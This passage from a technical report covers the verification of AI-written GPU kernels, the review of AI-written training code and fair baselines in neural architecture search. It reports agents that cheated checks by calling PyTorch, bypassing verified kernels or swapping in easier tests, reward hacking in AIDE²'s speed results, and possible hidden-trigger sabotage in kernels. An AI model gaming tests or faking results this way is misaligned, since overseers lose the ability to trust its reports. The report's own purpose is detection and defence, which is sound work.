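The revision fixed many of these tasks and replaced the few that its developers couldn't fix. It also added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions, and enlarged small problems so that they run for 1 to 15 milliseconds. Many had finished in microseconds, so most of the measured time was spent launching the kernel. Like NVIDIA's benchmark designers, the developers recommend checking any result that beats the hardware limit. For example, an H100 chip needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices at 16-bit precision.

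Martínez and Sorensen ran their audit on the revised version, so the softmax fault they found remained after these repairs. Larger inputs can make the fault worse, because the average softmax output shrinks as the list grows. Stanford Scaling Intelligence still advises people to inspect any kernel with a high score.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) later combined stricter correctness tests with a faster PyTorch baseline. The average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's. None of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. The faster baseline accounts for part of GPT-5.5's drop, so the drop doesn't measure how many kernels were wrong.

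### What stricter tests catch

Testing a kernel on inputs of different sizes is an easy way to catch more faults. Suppose a softmax kernel processes numbers in groups of four, and a row has only three. The kernel has to fill the fourth place with something that adds nothing to the sum. Minus infinity works, because its exponential is 0. If the kernel uses 0 instead, it adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. For a row of three zeros, each output should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. Rows of 4, 8 or 256 numbers leave no empty place to fill, so a test that uses only those lengths misses the fault.

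*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how well varied inputs catch such faults. Of its 24 kernels, 15 were correct and 9 had planted faults of the kind language models make. Each kernel ran on 30 random cases at each of two precisions, about 1,440 cases in all. The sizes deliberately included awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. A trusted program computed the right answers in 64-bit arithmetic to keep its own rounding errors negligible.

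All nine faulty kernels had passed a test with one fixed size but failed the new test. The 15 correct kernels passed the new test. The results for two more kernels, one correct and one faulty, were the same on five types of GPU. The faulty softmax kernel failed 13 of its 30 random cases. It passed all ten cases in a set of regular sizes and failed six of ten in a set of awkward sizes.

The softmax result is convincing, but some other results are harder to interpret. One kernel left out a factor of one half, which doubles every output. A fixed-size test with ordinary inputs and a tolerance of 0.0001 should catch that easily. Sarkar attributes the missed fault to a loose tolerance but doesn't report its value. Because the faults were planted, the study doesn't measure how often real AI-written kernels contain them.

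A higher-precision reference can also help set the tolerance. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) runs the trusted version in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the results differ. It allows a new kernel an error of about four times that difference, with a small minimum. At the minimum settings, the softmax kernel that returns zeros would have an error about 250 times the allowed amount.

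Their audit also looks for forbidden library calls. It replaces the result of a suspicious call with random noise and reruns the kernel. If the final output changes, the kernel was relying on that call.

Li and colleagues used the audit to assess six existing test programs on 716 kernels. Of the kernels that a program accepted and the audit could judge, 52% to 67% failed the audit, depending on the program. The collection included deliberately faulty examples, so these rates don't apply to typical AI-written kernels. A kernel could also fail the audit for a forbidden library call or a timing fault even if its output was right. Each test program also wrongly rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit.

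Some faults appear only on certain runs. In a data race, two threads use the same memory location without waiting for each other, and at least one of them writes to it. The result can depend on which thread gets there first. Engineers can look for races by running a kernel twice on the same input and comparing the outputs bit by bit. A difference may be a sign of a race, or the threads may only have added numbers in a different order. There may still be a race if the outputs match, because the threads may have reached the memory in the same order both times. Calling a kernel repeatedly with new inputs can also catch one that saves its first answer and returns it again.

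Race detectors monitor a kernel's memory accesses directly. NVIDIA's Racecheck tool caught the softmax kernel with the missing barrier, which had passed KernelBench. But Racecheck covers only the small, fast memory that nearby threads share, so it misses races in the GPU's main memory. It also reported races in some of NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication kernels, though Martínez and Sorensen think these reports may be false alarms.

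A kernel can read memory that doesn't belong to it and still pass its tests. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes code in which 64 threads each read one item from an array of 48. The last 16 threads read past the end, received zeros and never used them. The code ran without an error on three generations of NVIDIA chips, and NVIDIA's memory checker can miss such reads. The output is correct today, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that these reads will be harmless on future chips.

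Better tests can't rule out deliberate sabotage. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a softmax kernel could work normally except when its input contains a particular secret value. There are far too many possible inputs for random testing to find that value.

### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

A proof can cover every input at once by treating the inputs as symbols. Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, runs the trusted kernel and the new one on symbolic inputs to get a formula for each output. It then checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

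For two inputs, a simple softmax kernel gives this formula for the first output:

exp(x₁) ÷ [exp(x₁) + exp(x₂)]

Exponentials of large inputs can overflow, so fast kernels first subtract the larger input, M:

exp(x₁ − M) ÷ [exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M)]

Since exp(x − M) = exp(x) ÷ exp(M), every term in the second formula has the factor 1 ÷ exp(M), which cancels and leaves the first formula. Volta does this kind of algebra automatically. It also records which threads use each memory location between barriers, and rejects any kernel with a data race. The researchers proved that if one order of running the threads reveals no race, every other order gives the same result.

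Driscoll and colleagues verified four AI-written kernels: a convolution (an operation common in image models) and three matrix multiplications written by Anthropic's Claude Code. Each of these checks took less than a minute, and the slowest check in the study took less than three. Volta also rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they rely on threads staying in step in a way that NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

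Volta is fast partly because it handles only certain kernels. It needs the size of every array in advance, and the kernel's execution path can't depend on the data, which excludes sorting. It doesn't support square roots, which normalisation kernels need. It also checks only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way.

The proofs treat numbers as real numbers, with no rounding. Driscoll and colleagues chose this because almost every optimised kernel changes the order of its arithmetic, so a checker that required identical rounding would reject most of the kernels that engineers want to use.

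### ProofWright and Kuiper

Other systems use AI to write the proof. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add annotations to kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language. The annotations give each thread permissions for the memory it uses. A thread needs a full permission, worth 1, to write to a location, but any fraction of a permission is enough to read it. A verifier called VerCors checks that the permissions for each location never add up to more than 1. If one thread can write to a location, no other thread can use it at the same time, so there can't be a race.

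ProofWright proved memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of the kernels in KernelBench's Level 1, a set of 100 single-operation tasks. It proved that the kernel computes the right function for only 14%, all of them simple operations that treat each number separately, and those proofs use integers or real numbers. ProofWright added an average of about three minutes per kernel.

The researchers also describe a race in a kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that several rounds of tests and NVIDIA's race detector missed. The kernel handles four numbers per thread, and the fault affects the few left over when the length isn't a multiple of four. But in the published code, threads can collide only if each block has one or two threads, and a block normally has at least a hundred. The verifier correctly reports the race, because nothing in the kernel rules out such small blocks, but the fault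 is unlikely to matter in practice.

A finished kernel is hard to prove correct because its author may not have written it with a proof in mind. Martínez and Sorensen therefore had AI agents write new kernels in Kuiper, a language that checks a program and its proof together, then translates the program into CUDA. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, they produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks.

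The agents first wrote a kernel and tested it, because a failed test wastes much less effort than a failed proof. They then wrote a specification and a proof, and used the verifier's error messages to correct them. Most of the effort went into parts that many kernels could share. Once an agent had verified one loss function, three others took about 60 lines each.

For simple operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the proofs guarantee the exact floating-point result. There are 14 such tasks according to the paper's text and 22 according to its appendix. The other proofs show only that the kernel approximates the correct real-number formula, without limiting the size of the error. The matrix kernel that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 and the corrected version that differed by 0.03 both meet this specification. Engineers therefore still need a numerical test. All 100 kernels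 also passed the one in KernelBench.

The verified kernels are slower than hand-tuned CUDA because the agents wrote straightforward kernels without many of the usual optimisations. The proofs themselves add nothing to the running time. A few technical steps remain unproved because the researchers thought proving them by hand would be tedious and bring little benefit.

### Proofs that include rounding

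*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a system that translates the PyTorch definition and the CUDA kernel into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It works with 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of real numbers. Claude Opus 5 produced fully verified kernels for 22 of 30 KernelBench tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra for 11. Opus's kernels matched the PyTorch definition on all 30 tasks, but the system could prove only 23 of them free of races and memory errors.

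This method catches differences that disappear in real-number arithmetic. Floating-point numbers include both +0 and −0. One kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with +0, but it checked whether each number was less than zero. Since −0 is not less than zero, the kernel left it unchanged. A tolerance test would miss this because the two zeros count as equal. The difference is usually harmless, but dividing 1 by +0 gives plus infinity, while dividing 1 by −0 gives minus infinity.

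Functions such as the exponential are harder to verify, because different chips and libraries may round them differently. The proofs assume only that the kernel and the PyTorch version use the same exponential function, without defining how it behaves. When GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential in one kernel, the proof failed, and the model went back to the standard one.

The specification for a matrix multiplication also fixes the order of the additions, which makes an exact proof possible but excludes much of the reordering that makes kernels fast. Browne and colleagues were not trying to write fast kernels, so their results don't show whether the method would work for heavily optimised ones.

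### Verifying production kernels

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) verified more complicated kernels, including some that people had written for real software. Their system, also called LARK, first checks for races. An AI agent then divides the kernel into segments, and Lean checks that together they do the same as the original. Finally, agents prove that the segments compute the PyTorch operation. An agent's mistake makes the proof fail, but can't make Lean accept a false proof.

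LARK verified nine of ten kernels from open-source projects, most of them for running language models. It rejected the tenth because one thread read a value that another thread might be changing. The kernel never used that value, so the race was harmless. Zhang and colleagues accept such rejections so that LARK never passes a kernel with a race.

The researchers had to adapt the kernels first, and the proofs apply only to the adapted versions. Nine of the ten adapted versions differed slightly in meaning from the originals, for example by using 32-bit positions instead of 64-bit ones. To check that LARK wasn't accepting everything, they made 42 faulty kernels by changing one thing in a verified kernel, such as a loop limit or a barrier. LARK rejected all 42.

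These proofs need far more computation than Volta's. Claude Opus 5.5 verified five production kernels and read between 62 million and 223 million tokens for each, counting repeated readings of the same text. A company could justify that for a kernel it will run for months, but not for each of the thousands of candidates in a search. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest saving proofs for promising kernels that have already passed ordinary tests.

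### What people still have to read

Besides a specification, a kernel proof needs a description of how the chip and the programming language behave. The table shows what people must still trust or check with each method.

| Method | What it verifies | Arithmetic | What people must trust or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Finished low-level GPU code | Real numbers | That the trusted kernel is right and that all thread blocks behave like the first |
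| ProofWright | CUDA kernels | Integers or real numbers | The conditions the proof assumes, and a translation step that people check by hand |
| Kuiper | New kernels in its own language | Mostly idealised real numbers | The specification, the unproved steps and the translation into CUDA |
| Browne and colleagues | Simple CUDA kernels | 32-bit floating point | The CUDA translator, the automatic solver and the use of matching exponential functions |
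| LARK | Low-level code for NVIDIA and AMD chips | Exact numbers | The model of the chip and the Lean version of the PyTorch operation |

Specifications are reusable and much shorter than kernels, but people still need to read them carefully. If an AI system wrote a softmax specification that required only outputs from 0 to 1, a kernel that returns only zeros would meet it. Martínez and Sorensen say their agents rarely wrote weak specifications when the instructions stressed verification, but they still had a person review every kernel before accepting it.

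The researchers also had to watch for cheating outside the proof. Early in the project, agents wrote programs that simply called PyTorch, bypassed the verified kernel, or replaced the benchmark's test with an easier one. Kuiper also has a command that accepts a claim without proof, so they searched every kernel for it.

The guarantees also differ. LARK's model of the chip has unlimited memory, so a kernel can pass even if it writes beyond the end of an array. ProofWright checks for that fault but usually can't prove that the output is correct.

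Neither Volta nor LARK supports asynchronous operations, which let a kernel fetch new data while it is still working on the old. LARK's proofs also tend to cost more as kernels get longer. Amazon's AI-written kernels are typically more than 20 times as long as the matrix multiplication kernel that Zhang and colleagues use as their main example, which has about 300 lines, so proving one of Amazon's correct would probably cost much more.

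## How AI-written training code is reviewed

A kernel performs one operation, and engineers can specify its correct output. The training code around the kernels is harder to check because much of it involves choices that have no trusted answer for comparison. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, faster than people can read it.

### Why mistakes in training code are often silent

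Each part of the training code can go wrong without stopping the run, as these examples show.

| Part | What it does | A mistake that doesn't stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Reads text, splits it into tokens and groups them into batches | It skips the last file in every folder |
| Loss | Measures the error in the model's predictions | It counts the filler tokens that pad out short texts |
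| Optimizer | Adjusts the weights | It shrinks the adjustments twice as fast as planned |
| Distributed communication | Combines the results from many chips | It gives every chip equal weight, though some processed more text |
| Evaluation scripts | Run the model on tests and mark its answers | They mark "1,000" wrong because the answer key has "1000" |

A program usually crashes because it reaches an instruction it can't carry out, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't fit. None of these mistakes creates such an instruction. The faulty code still produces numbers in the right format, and training still reduces the loss, which is whatever error the code measures. The finished model works, but perhaps less well than it could have. Nobody knows in advance exactly what the final loss should be, so a slightly worse one doesn't stand out. To check whether a mistake had made it worse,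 engineers would have to repeat the run without the mistake, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

### The gradient accumulation error of 2024

Training code adjusts a model's weights using a gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If a large batch of text doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, the code can use gradient accumulation, which means processing several smaller batches and adding up their gradients before updating the weights. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, gives an example that replaces one batch of 32 texts with four batches of eight. Both methods should produce the same result.

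In several widely used libraries, it wasn't. Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The average over all 100 tokens is

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) ÷ 100 = 2.2

The faulty code averaged the two averages:

(4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.0

Each token in the short batch then counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The gradient has the same imbalance, so the model learns more from the short batch than it should.

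If both batches have 50 tokens, the two methods agree, so testing on texts of equal length does not reveal the error. As muellerzr explains in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, real texts differ in length. Even with unequal lengths, the reported loss looks right if both batches happen to have the same average loss, but the gradient is still wrong.

A user noticed the error by comparing training runs. The losses with gradient accumulation on didn't match the losses with it off, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024). Daniel and Michael published a fix for their training library, Unsloth, on 15 October 2024 (*Bugs in LLM Training*, 2024), and Hugging Face described the problem in its own library the next day. According to Plushcap, a website that summarises company blogs, someone had first identified the problem in 2021, which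 would mean it survived for about three years in publicly available code.

The error also occurred in training on several chips, where one chip may process 10 tokens and another 90. Daniel and Michael warned that it therefore affected large training runs too.

Some programmers disputed that it was an error. In a Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, one argued that the old method weighted every text equally, while the new one weights every token equally. Another replied that only the new method maximises the probability of the training data. Either weighting could be reasonable, but the choice shouldn't depend on a setting that exists to save memory. Engineers could check the code against that requirement, but many other parts of training code have no such specification.

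A contributor to Unsloth, mmathew23, later found a related fault in which one version of Hugging Face's library made the training code scale down the loss twice for some models. With four accumulation steps, a second division by four would make the loss a quarter of its proper size.

### How much of the code AI writes

People wrote the faulty accumulation code, but AI systems now write much more of the code that laboratories depend on. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

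The 80% figure is the share of production code lines. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining 20%. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure separates training code from the code for Anthropic's website and other products, so the share for training code could be higher or lower.

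Other laboratories give similar figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the share of AI-written code there at 80%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. People at Google still seem to be closely involved. *递归自我改进* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, reports that only 11.9% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they join the shared code) had little human interaction.

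When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its staff had used early versions of the model to debug its training. In July it published a self-improvement score of 57.9% for GPT-5.6, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5, based on tasks such as repairing research systems and improving training recipes. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) cautions that OpenAI has not published the full tasks or how it weights them, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 completed 57.9% of them.

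A newer Anthropic figure measures work instead of lines of code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's claim that Claude completes about a quarter of its AI research and development work largely by itself, under human supervision. Bodkin and colleagues point out that work can meet this definition even if the supervisor approves the output without understanding it.

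Anthropic has each new model speed up some training code, and the results show how quickly the models have improved at this well-defined task. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training would run 52 times as fast.

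Claude also does well when a fault is obvious. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background text. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that the company estimates would normally take two to three days. Claude could check each attempt by seeing whether the crash recurred, which would not have been possible with the accumulation error.

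### Tests, readers and automatic reviewers

Tests require the least effort of any check. To catch the accumulation error, engineers can process texts of unequal length with and without gradient accumulation and compare the gradients. Another common test checks whether a small model can memorise a few texts, which it should be able to do if the loss and the optimizer roughly work. Code with the accumulation error would probably pass that test, because the model can still memorise the texts when some tokens count too much.

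People can catch mistakes that no test covers, but accounts differ on how much code they still read. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers must check AI-written code line by line because it too often doesn't work. But in July 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, described a workflow there in which automatic reviews are one of the main safeguards and people step in only for exceptions. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

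These accounts may describe different teams or kinds of code. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading laboratory that publishes measurements of how well its staff understand what the AI systems produce. So outsiders can't tell how much of the training code people read.

Some companies have deliberately abandoned human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Supporters of this approach see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from speeding up software development. Opponents want people to remain accountable for every change.

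At Anthropic, an automatic reviewer based on Claude now reads each proposed change and looks for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service. The company's engineers had let all of these bugs through.

Anthropic's test of Claude as a code reviewer is weaker evidence about training code. The bugs in the test had caused incidents, so people had already noticed them, while a training bug with no obvious symptoms might never be found and included in such a test. Claude would also have missed about two thirds of the bugs tested, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it raises false alarms. When Claude also writes the code, it may miss the same kinds of mistakes when writing and reviewing.

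Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck as it merges more code. If writing a change and reviewing it each take a day, making the writing instant only halves the total time. The company then has to find more reviewers, accept the delay or let some changes through with less human attention.

### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests at a company that sells customer-support software, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

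| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

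The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to reverse many more changes if AI had filled the code with obvious faults.

A reversion rate counts only faults that someone notices and fixes by undoing the change, but engineers may write a repair instead. He and colleagues looked for extra repairs in the two weeks after AI-written changes and found no sign of them, but they couldn't tell whether a repair touched the same files. The rate also misses code that works today but will be hard to modify later. And the number of reversals can grow even when their share of changes is stable. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

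Training code makes the first of these problems worse. An error in it can leave a model slightly worse than it could have been, and nobody complains about that the way customers might complain about a broken support page. The accumulation error would not have raised a reversion rate while it went unnoticed.

Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects, whose code is probably closer to a laboratory's training code. They compared pull requests from the second quarter of 2026 with those from early 2024. The number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes, some of which may contain AI-written code that left no trace. Fewer comments per line suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but the drop could also occur because longer changes include more routine code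 that needs no comment.

AI-written code may also take people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

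Bodkin and colleagues propose testing staff as well as code through "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it. Auditors could check a random sample of the work. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No leading laboratory has yet tried the method. Staff who understand their code can also still overlook a mistake in it, as the accumulation error shows.

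### Flint, a model built with automated research

In October 2026, the startup Recursive (not the chip-design firm Ricursive Intelligence) released Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and AI agents built the model from scratch in under four months. An automated research system, the Eureka Machine, proposed ideas, wrote code to test them, and used the results to decide what to try next. It contributed to the data, optimizers, training recipes and training software.

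Storing a model's weights in fewer bits saves memory but makes the model less accurate. One of the Eureka Machine's changes was to add a stage to the training that follows this compression. In that stage, the compressed model trains on its own earlier responses, with the uncompressed model as its teacher. Recursive says this nearly halved the number of training steps compared with its baseline, and that the compressed model scores within 0.7 points of the original.

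Almost all of Recursive's published evidence for Flint is outcome evaluation. The company ran the model at least five times on each benchmark. On one that allowed internet access, it counted any solution the model had looked up as a failure. These are sensible precautions against inflated scores. Recursive has also released the model's weights, so others can repeat the tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the chip company Nvidia measured a 55% speedup on its own machines from code the system had written.

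Recursive's announcement doesn't describe how anyone reviewed the training code. Flint's scores show that the code worked well enough to produce a competitive model, but a mistake that triggered no error could still have lowered them by a few points. The company says only that its system "helped develop" nearly every part, so it's unclear how much of the code people wrote or corrected.

### AIDE² and its hidden tests

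Weco, a startup that sells software for automated experiments, had an AI system rewrite the program that does the research. Weco explains that its original agent, AIDE, searches for better code by proposing a change, running the new version, measuring it with a user-defined score, and building on promising versions. In AIDE², an outer program rewrites the agent and keeps the versions that do better within a fixed testing budget, according to AI Engineer, an industry site. The underlying language model stays the same.

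According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco announced on 14 July 2026 a system that had run for eight days without human help and produced seven successive improvements. The final agent beat one that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years, including on tasks the search hadn't used.

Some of the speedups the system reported along the way weren't real. AI-written kernels have produced misleadingly fast timings in a similar way. Suppose a speed test always uses the same 1,000 inputs. A program that stores the correct answers will look extremely fast, and a search that keeps the best-scoring program will keep that one.

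A hidden test uses inputs that the agent can't see, so stored answers don't help. The scoring program also has to run where the agent can't edit it. 虎嗅网 reports that hidden tests and private scoring worked better against cheating than instructions telling the agent not to cheat. These two measures reduced reward hacking in AIDE² but didn't eliminate it. Flaws in the scoring itself can remain. For example, a timer that stops too early also gives false results on hidden inputs. Repeatedly choosing the version with the best hidden score can also favour versions that exploit such a flaw.

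Measuring improvement well may matter as much as building a better agent. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *who evaluates the evaluator* that self-improving systems eventually stop improving, and that how far they get depends partly on how well their developers measure improvement. Checking accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement in a study called "RSI Tax", according to 虎嗅网.

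Weco claims to have reached only the first level of its self-improvement scale. AIDE² produced a better research agent, but Weco hasn't shown that the new agent is also better at improving other agents.

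## Neural architecture search and the problem of fair comparison

Training code is wrong if it doesn't do what the engineer intended. An architecture can rarely be wrong in that sense, so researchers evaluate it by training it and comparing the result with a baseline. In neural architecture search (NAS), a program generates and tests the architectures. For years, weak baselines made these programs look better than they were.

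### The three parts of a search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search into a space of designs, a method for choosing among them, and a way to estimate how good each one is.

Most search spaces cover only a small building block, called a cell, and people decide how to stack copies of it. Suppose a cell has two nodes. Each node applies one of four functions to the cell's input or to the output of an earlier node. The first node has one possible input and the second has two, so there are (1 × 4) × (2 × 4) = 32 possible cells. The number grows quickly with more nodes, and a public collection of image-recognition cells with seven nodes contains 423,624 cells.

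The simplest search method is random search, which *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) defines as giving every design an equal chance of being tried, regardless of earlier results. Other methods use those results to decide what to try next.

Training a design fully gives the most reliable estimate of its quality. Training it briefly, training a small version or reusing weights from other designs takes less compute but is less reliable.

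An improvement in any of the three parts can produce a better network, so a good network isn't evidence of a good search method. If people have already filled the search space with good designs, a randomly chosen design will also do well.

### From reinforcement learning to shared weights

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google began the modern line of work on neural architecture search in 2016, using reinforcement learning. A controller network generated a design one choice at a time, the program trained a network with that design, and the trained network's accuracy became the controller's reward. AlphaChip later used a similar loop with a proxy measure that was quick to compute, but Zoph and Le had to train a network for every reward. According to Li and Talwalkar, Zoph and Le's language-model search took about 10,000 processor-days, and a later image search of the same type took 2,000 GPU-days.

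Evolutionary methods use a population of designs instead of a controller. They make a small change to a good design, train the result and keep the best. One such search, which took 3,150 GPU-days, produced AmoebaNet, which misclassified 2.55% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

In 2018, a method called ENAS reduced the compute needed for a search to about one GPU-day by sharing weights between candidate architectures. Each candidate is part of one large network, so a new candidate reuses weights already trained in earlier ones.

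DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, also shares weights but doesn't try separate designs. At each connection it runs all the possible operations and mixes their outputs:

output = p₁·o₁(x) + p₂·o₂(x) + … + pₖ·oₖ(x)

The o's are the operations, and the p's are positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts the p's along with the ordinary weights. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest p at each connection and deletes the others. If three operations have p's of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the two deleted operations made up 60% of the mixture, so the mixture's score may be a poor predictor of the final network's score. DARTS still reached an average error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 in about five GPU-days.

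### Why shared weights can rank candidates wrongly

Suppose three candidates share a single weight, w, and have these losses:

- A: 0.3 + (w − 1)²
- B: 0.2 + (w − 1)²
- C: 0.1 + (w − 4)²

If each candidate trains alone, it finds its own best w, and the losses are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, so C is best. If they share w and train equally often, w settles at the average of their best values, (1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2. The losses are then 1.3, 1.2 and 4.1, so C is worst. Sharing weights favours designs that work well with the weights that suit most of the candidates.

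In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues measured the effect on the 32-cell space above. They trained every cell separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and compared the resulting ranking with those from ten runs of shared weights. Kendall's rank correlation averaged −0.004, so the shared-weight rankings were essentially unrelated to the true one. For image cells, the correlation fell from 0.441 in the smallest space to 0.195 in the largest.

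Yu and colleagues then gave ENAS the true accuracies of the image cells. Its chance of finding a better cell than random search did on the same budget rose from 7% to 90%. The search method was working, but the shared weights had been producing poor accuracy estimates.

Researchers still use shared weights because they save a lot of compute. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses them to search, but re-ranks the candidates independently before training the winner.

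### Four candidates and two rankings

Short training runs can also give misleading results. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained the resulting designs from scratch on CIFAR-10. They recorded the test error after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and again after 600.

| Candidate | Error at 100 epochs | Rank | Error at 600 epochs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.63% | 2 | 2.92% | 2 |
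| 2 | 7.67% | 3 | 2.77% | 1 |
| 3 | 8.38% | 4 | 3.00% | 3 |
| 4 | 7.51% | 1 | 3.05% | 4 |

Four candidates form six pairs. The two rankings agree that candidates 1 and 2 are both better than candidate 3, and disagree about the other four pairs. Kendall's correlation is therefore

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs = (2 − 4) ÷ 6 = −0.33

A researcher who stopped at 100 epochs would have picked candidate 4, which finished last. But four candidates are too few to show that short training is generally misleading. Of the 24 ways to order four items, nine differ from a given order at least this much, so a random ranking would do this badly 37.5% of the time.

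Scores from short training sometimes predict fairly well how designs will rank after longer training. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) tested this for image segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. It compared the scores of 40 designs during the search with their scores after longer training. Spearman's rank correlation, another measure that is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.90 for the 20 random designs and 0.73 for the 20 that the search had chosen. The chosen designs were probably more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

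### Random search as a baseline

The DARTS paper's random baseline tried only 8 designs on a language task and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS. Their program trained each random design for one epoch, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 epochs. It tried more than 300 designs on the language task and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

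They also tried random search with shared weights. The language results in the table are perplexities, or e raised to the loss. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Language perplexity | Average CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

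Most of DARTS's apparent advantage on the language task disappeared once random search had a fair budget. It kept a smaller lead on the image task. The winning 55.5 was partly luck, since a second run with different random seeds scored a worse 56.5. Li and Talwalkar looked at 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018 and found that none gave enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

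Yu and colleagues used an even simpler baseline, one random design per run with no search. Over ten runs on the language task, ENAS averaged a perplexity of 59.9, the random designs 60.1, DARTS 60.6 and a method called NAO 62.0. On CIFAR-10, the three methods beat the random designs by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues concluded that none was better than random by a significant margin. For CIFAR-10, "significant" refers to the size of the gain, because their own statistical tests suggest that the small leads of ENAS and NAO were real.

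### Training tricks that mattered more than the architecture

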